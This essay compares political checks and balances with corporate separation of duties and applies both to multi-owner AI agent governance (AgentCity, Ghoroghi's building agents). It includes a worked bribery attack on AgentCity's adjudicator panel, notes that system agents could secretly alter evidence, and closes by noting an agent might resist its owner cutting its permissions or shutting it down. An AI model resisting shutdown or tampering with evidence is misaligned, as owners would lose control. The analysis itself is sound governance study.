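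Voters don't always want checks on their leaders. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) argues that a president without checks can take more for himself, which makes him more expensive for a rich elite to bribe. A poor majority may accept some theft in exchange for a president who will still tax the rich. The paper supports this with cases from Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela and with survey data. In Laffont and Martimort's model of regulators, division makes bribery harder because each regulator knows less and so has less to sell. Whether dividing power or knowledge makes officials easier to bribe therefore depends on what each official can offer a briber.

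Both political results come from simplified models, and neither measures how much a particular country gains from its constitution. But they do show that the number of branches is a poor measure of how well voters are protected, just as the number of approvals is a poor measure of how safe a payment is.

### Where the contrast weakens

Madison saw less contrast between the two than the table suggests. In Federalist 51, he wrote that people used rival interests as a safeguard in private as well as public affairs, especially when arranging "subordinate" offices so that each could check another. The offices of storekeeper and treasurer would fit that description.

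Companies also have controls that apply to their top executives. In a US company listed on a stock exchange, an audit committee of independent directors hires and oversees the external auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires this, so the chief executive can't change the rule or dismiss an auditor who finds a problem. This arrangement is close to having an independent branch of government. It protects shareholders from managers, whereas the controls on the filter purchase protect the firm from its clerks. However, the company still pays the auditor, who can criticize the accounts but can't veto a payment.

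Clark and Wilson's rule bars anyone who certifies a program from running it. Like the separation of lawmakers from officials, it stops people from using exceptions they have written for themselves. But Locke's legislators also have to obey the laws they pass, which gives them a reason to be careful. The certifier never uses the program, so a bad design may cause her no trouble. She also works for the firm, which can replace her if she refuses to certify something.

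Governments also routinely use ordinary separation of duties. The Texas Comptroller's reviews looked for state employees who held conflicting permissions, just as a private auditor would. A legislature may vote $5 million for water filters, and an agency may then have one employee approve each invoice and another release the money. The vote limits the agency as a whole, while the two employees limit each other. Legislators may set such limits for political reasons. In a model by the economists Grossman and Helpman, they impose a binding cap on the budget when the executive serves a narrower group of voters than powerful legislators do.

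Many democracies don't keep the branches fully apart either. In a British-style system, the leaders of the majority party in parliament run the executive. Lawyers also disagree about what the US version requires. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, contrasts a strict school with one that welcomes a more disorderly interaction between branches. On the strict view, a court only has to ask whether a branch has kept to its own kind of power. This resembles checking a user's action against a list of permitted actions, and it leaves out the rivalry between branches that Madison was counting on.

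In these cases, most of the distinctions in the table are less clear. The remaining question for any division of authority, in a firm or a state, is whether the person it is meant to restrain can also cancel it.

### AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a constitution for AI agents that belong to different people. They argue that in such a group no single owner can inspect all the agents or impose rules on them. AgentCity divides power into three branches:

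- **Agents legislate.** They vote on which tasks to do, with what budgets, deadlines and standards.
- **Software executes.** The agents' decisions become smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together.
- **Humans adjudicate.** Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose money if the agent misbehaves.

At least five agents must sponsor a proposal. Agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then rank all the options. The vote counts only if at least 60% of them take part. Software checks the winning proposal against fixed limits, such as the budget. A system-provided agent then fills in a contract template, and a final check confirms that the contract matches the proposal.

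The agents' legislative power is limited. Humans write the constitution and the rules of procedure, and decide how AgentCity scores agents that bid for a task. By default, the score is 0.6 times the agent's reputation and fit for the job, plus 0.4 times the share of the budget it would save. Suppose the budget for some filters is $12,000 and two bidders fit the job perfectly. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids $11,000 and scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1/12) ≈ 0.573. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it would have to bid less than $3,800 to win. If the agents could vote on the weights, established ones might raise the weight on reputation to keep newcomers out.

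AgentCity doesn't satisfy Vile's definition because the same agents may vote on tasks and then bid for them. An agent could sponsor a task with a generous budget and requirements that only it meets. This is the danger Locke described, of lawmakers who suit the law to their own advantage. Other agents might vote the proposal down, and a fairness rule limits how many tasks one agent can win.

#### The panel at the top

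A panel of human adjudicators can freeze agents, punish their owners and amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang require the panel to have at least five members and recommend seven. Nobody may judge a case that involves an agent linked to them, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Members also put down a deposit, which they lose if two thirds of the panel vote to take it.

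Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough adjudicators would cost 67–80% of the value at stake, and conclude that it would make no economic sense. But a thief who could take the full value would still profit. If a project is worth $700,000 and each of seven adjudicators deposits $100,000, bribing five of them by covering their deposits costs $500,000 and leaves the thief $200,000. The bribes could be smaller still if the adjudicators thought they would probably keep their deposits, since the two who weren't bribed couldn't punish the other five.

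Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the design has no defence left if the adjudicators are compromised and most of the agents are hostile. They also assume they can trust the system's own agents, which register members, run debates and write the contracts. Those agents can't vote, but one could influence the result by secretly altering the evidence before a debate.

#### An experiment without results

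Ruan and Zhang registered their hypotheses in advance. In the main experiment, 200 simulated agents share a pool of resources and work on 250 tasks over 200 rounds. A second experiment varies the number of agents from 50 to 1,000. The main experiment compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Rules |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Emergent | Instructions in the agents' prompts |
| Structural | Smart contracts that the agents vote on |
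| Full | The same contracts, with payments, penalties and adjudication |

Halfway through, the researchers add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and declare a completed stage defective. They predict that agents will finish more than 80% of the project's stages under the full arrangement and less than 40% under the baseline.

The April 2026 version of the AgentCity paper reports no results because the experiments were still in progress. Pilot studies used only five agents and mock contracts, so there is no evidence yet that AgentCity works at the planned scale.

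Good results would not settle the main question of whether agents should vote on the rules. None of the four arrangements has a single owner who writes fixed rules and enforces them with software, which is the obvious alternative, so the experiment might show only that enforced rules work better than none. It also replaces the human adjudicators with a program that follows fixed rules, and it doesn't test dishonest owners, the people a constitution would most need to restrain.

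*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a companion working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, applies the same three branches to work both within and between enterprises. Its case study, an international financial settlement, is a design rather than a test. Here "legislation" includes setting the terms of one job, which another party performs and a third verifies. These steps closely resemble an order, a delivery and a receiving report. Within one enterprise, this is mostly separation of duties with political names, unless something outside the enterprise prevents its owner from changing the rules.

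### Who controls the party that sets permissions

A firm can limit its administrator by requiring a second administrator to approve every change to permissions, which applies separation of duties one level higher. But somebody hires both administrators and can tell them what to approve, and adding a third level leaves the same problem one level up. The chain of authority ends with the owner, or with a law that the owner can't change.

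A constitution is meant to replace the chain with a loop. In the United States, Congress can remove a president, the president nominates judges, and judges can strike down laws that Congress passes. Voters choose the members of Congress and, indirectly, the president. Each controls part of the system, and none can easily rewrite all of it alone. The loop can still fail if one party captures several branches or if voters decide to remove the checks.

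The case for a loop is strongest when agents serve different owners who share something none of them should control alone. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers buildings where landlords, tenants and energy companies might each have an agent. Suppose the tenants' agent tries to keep the flats at 20°C, the landlord's agent tries to spend less on gas, and the electricity company's agent tries to cut demand at six in the evening. If the landlord's administrator sets everyone's permissions, he can stop the tenants' agent from turning up the heat. Narrow permissions and a second approval from another of the landlord's agents wouldn't help the tenants.

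Ghoroghi proposes rules that bind every agent and are harder to change than everyday settings such as the target temperature. A computer model of the building would check each command before it reached the boiler and block any that broke the rules. The model could be wrong, for instance if a sensor had drifted, so he also asks who would audit it and how a tenant could appeal. He presents the proposal as a research agenda and leaves both questions open.

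Agents with different owners don't always need a new constitution. When the firm's buying agent orders filters from a supplier's sales agent, neither firm can change the contract alone, and a court can settle a dispute. Each firm can use ordinary separation of duties for its own agents. A shared set of rules becomes more useful when many owners depend on one another's behaviour and contracts between pairs of them would leave gaps, as with a building's shared heating.

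If all the agents belong to one firm, the engineering model has clear advantages. The owner is responsible for what they do, so she should be able to correct their permissions quickly. Letting the agents vote on their own budgets would make it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad payment, and would let an attacker who took over enough of them change the rules. Customers and lenders may still need protection from the owner, but auditors, regulators and courts can provide it without giving the agents political power.

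Madison's remedy would also be risky inside a firm. He wanted office-holders to defend their own powers, and an AI agent with that motive might resist when its owner tried to reduce its permissions or switch it off. The firm needs a payment agent that will refuse to pay a false invoice, even if another agent tells it to, but will accept being replaced.
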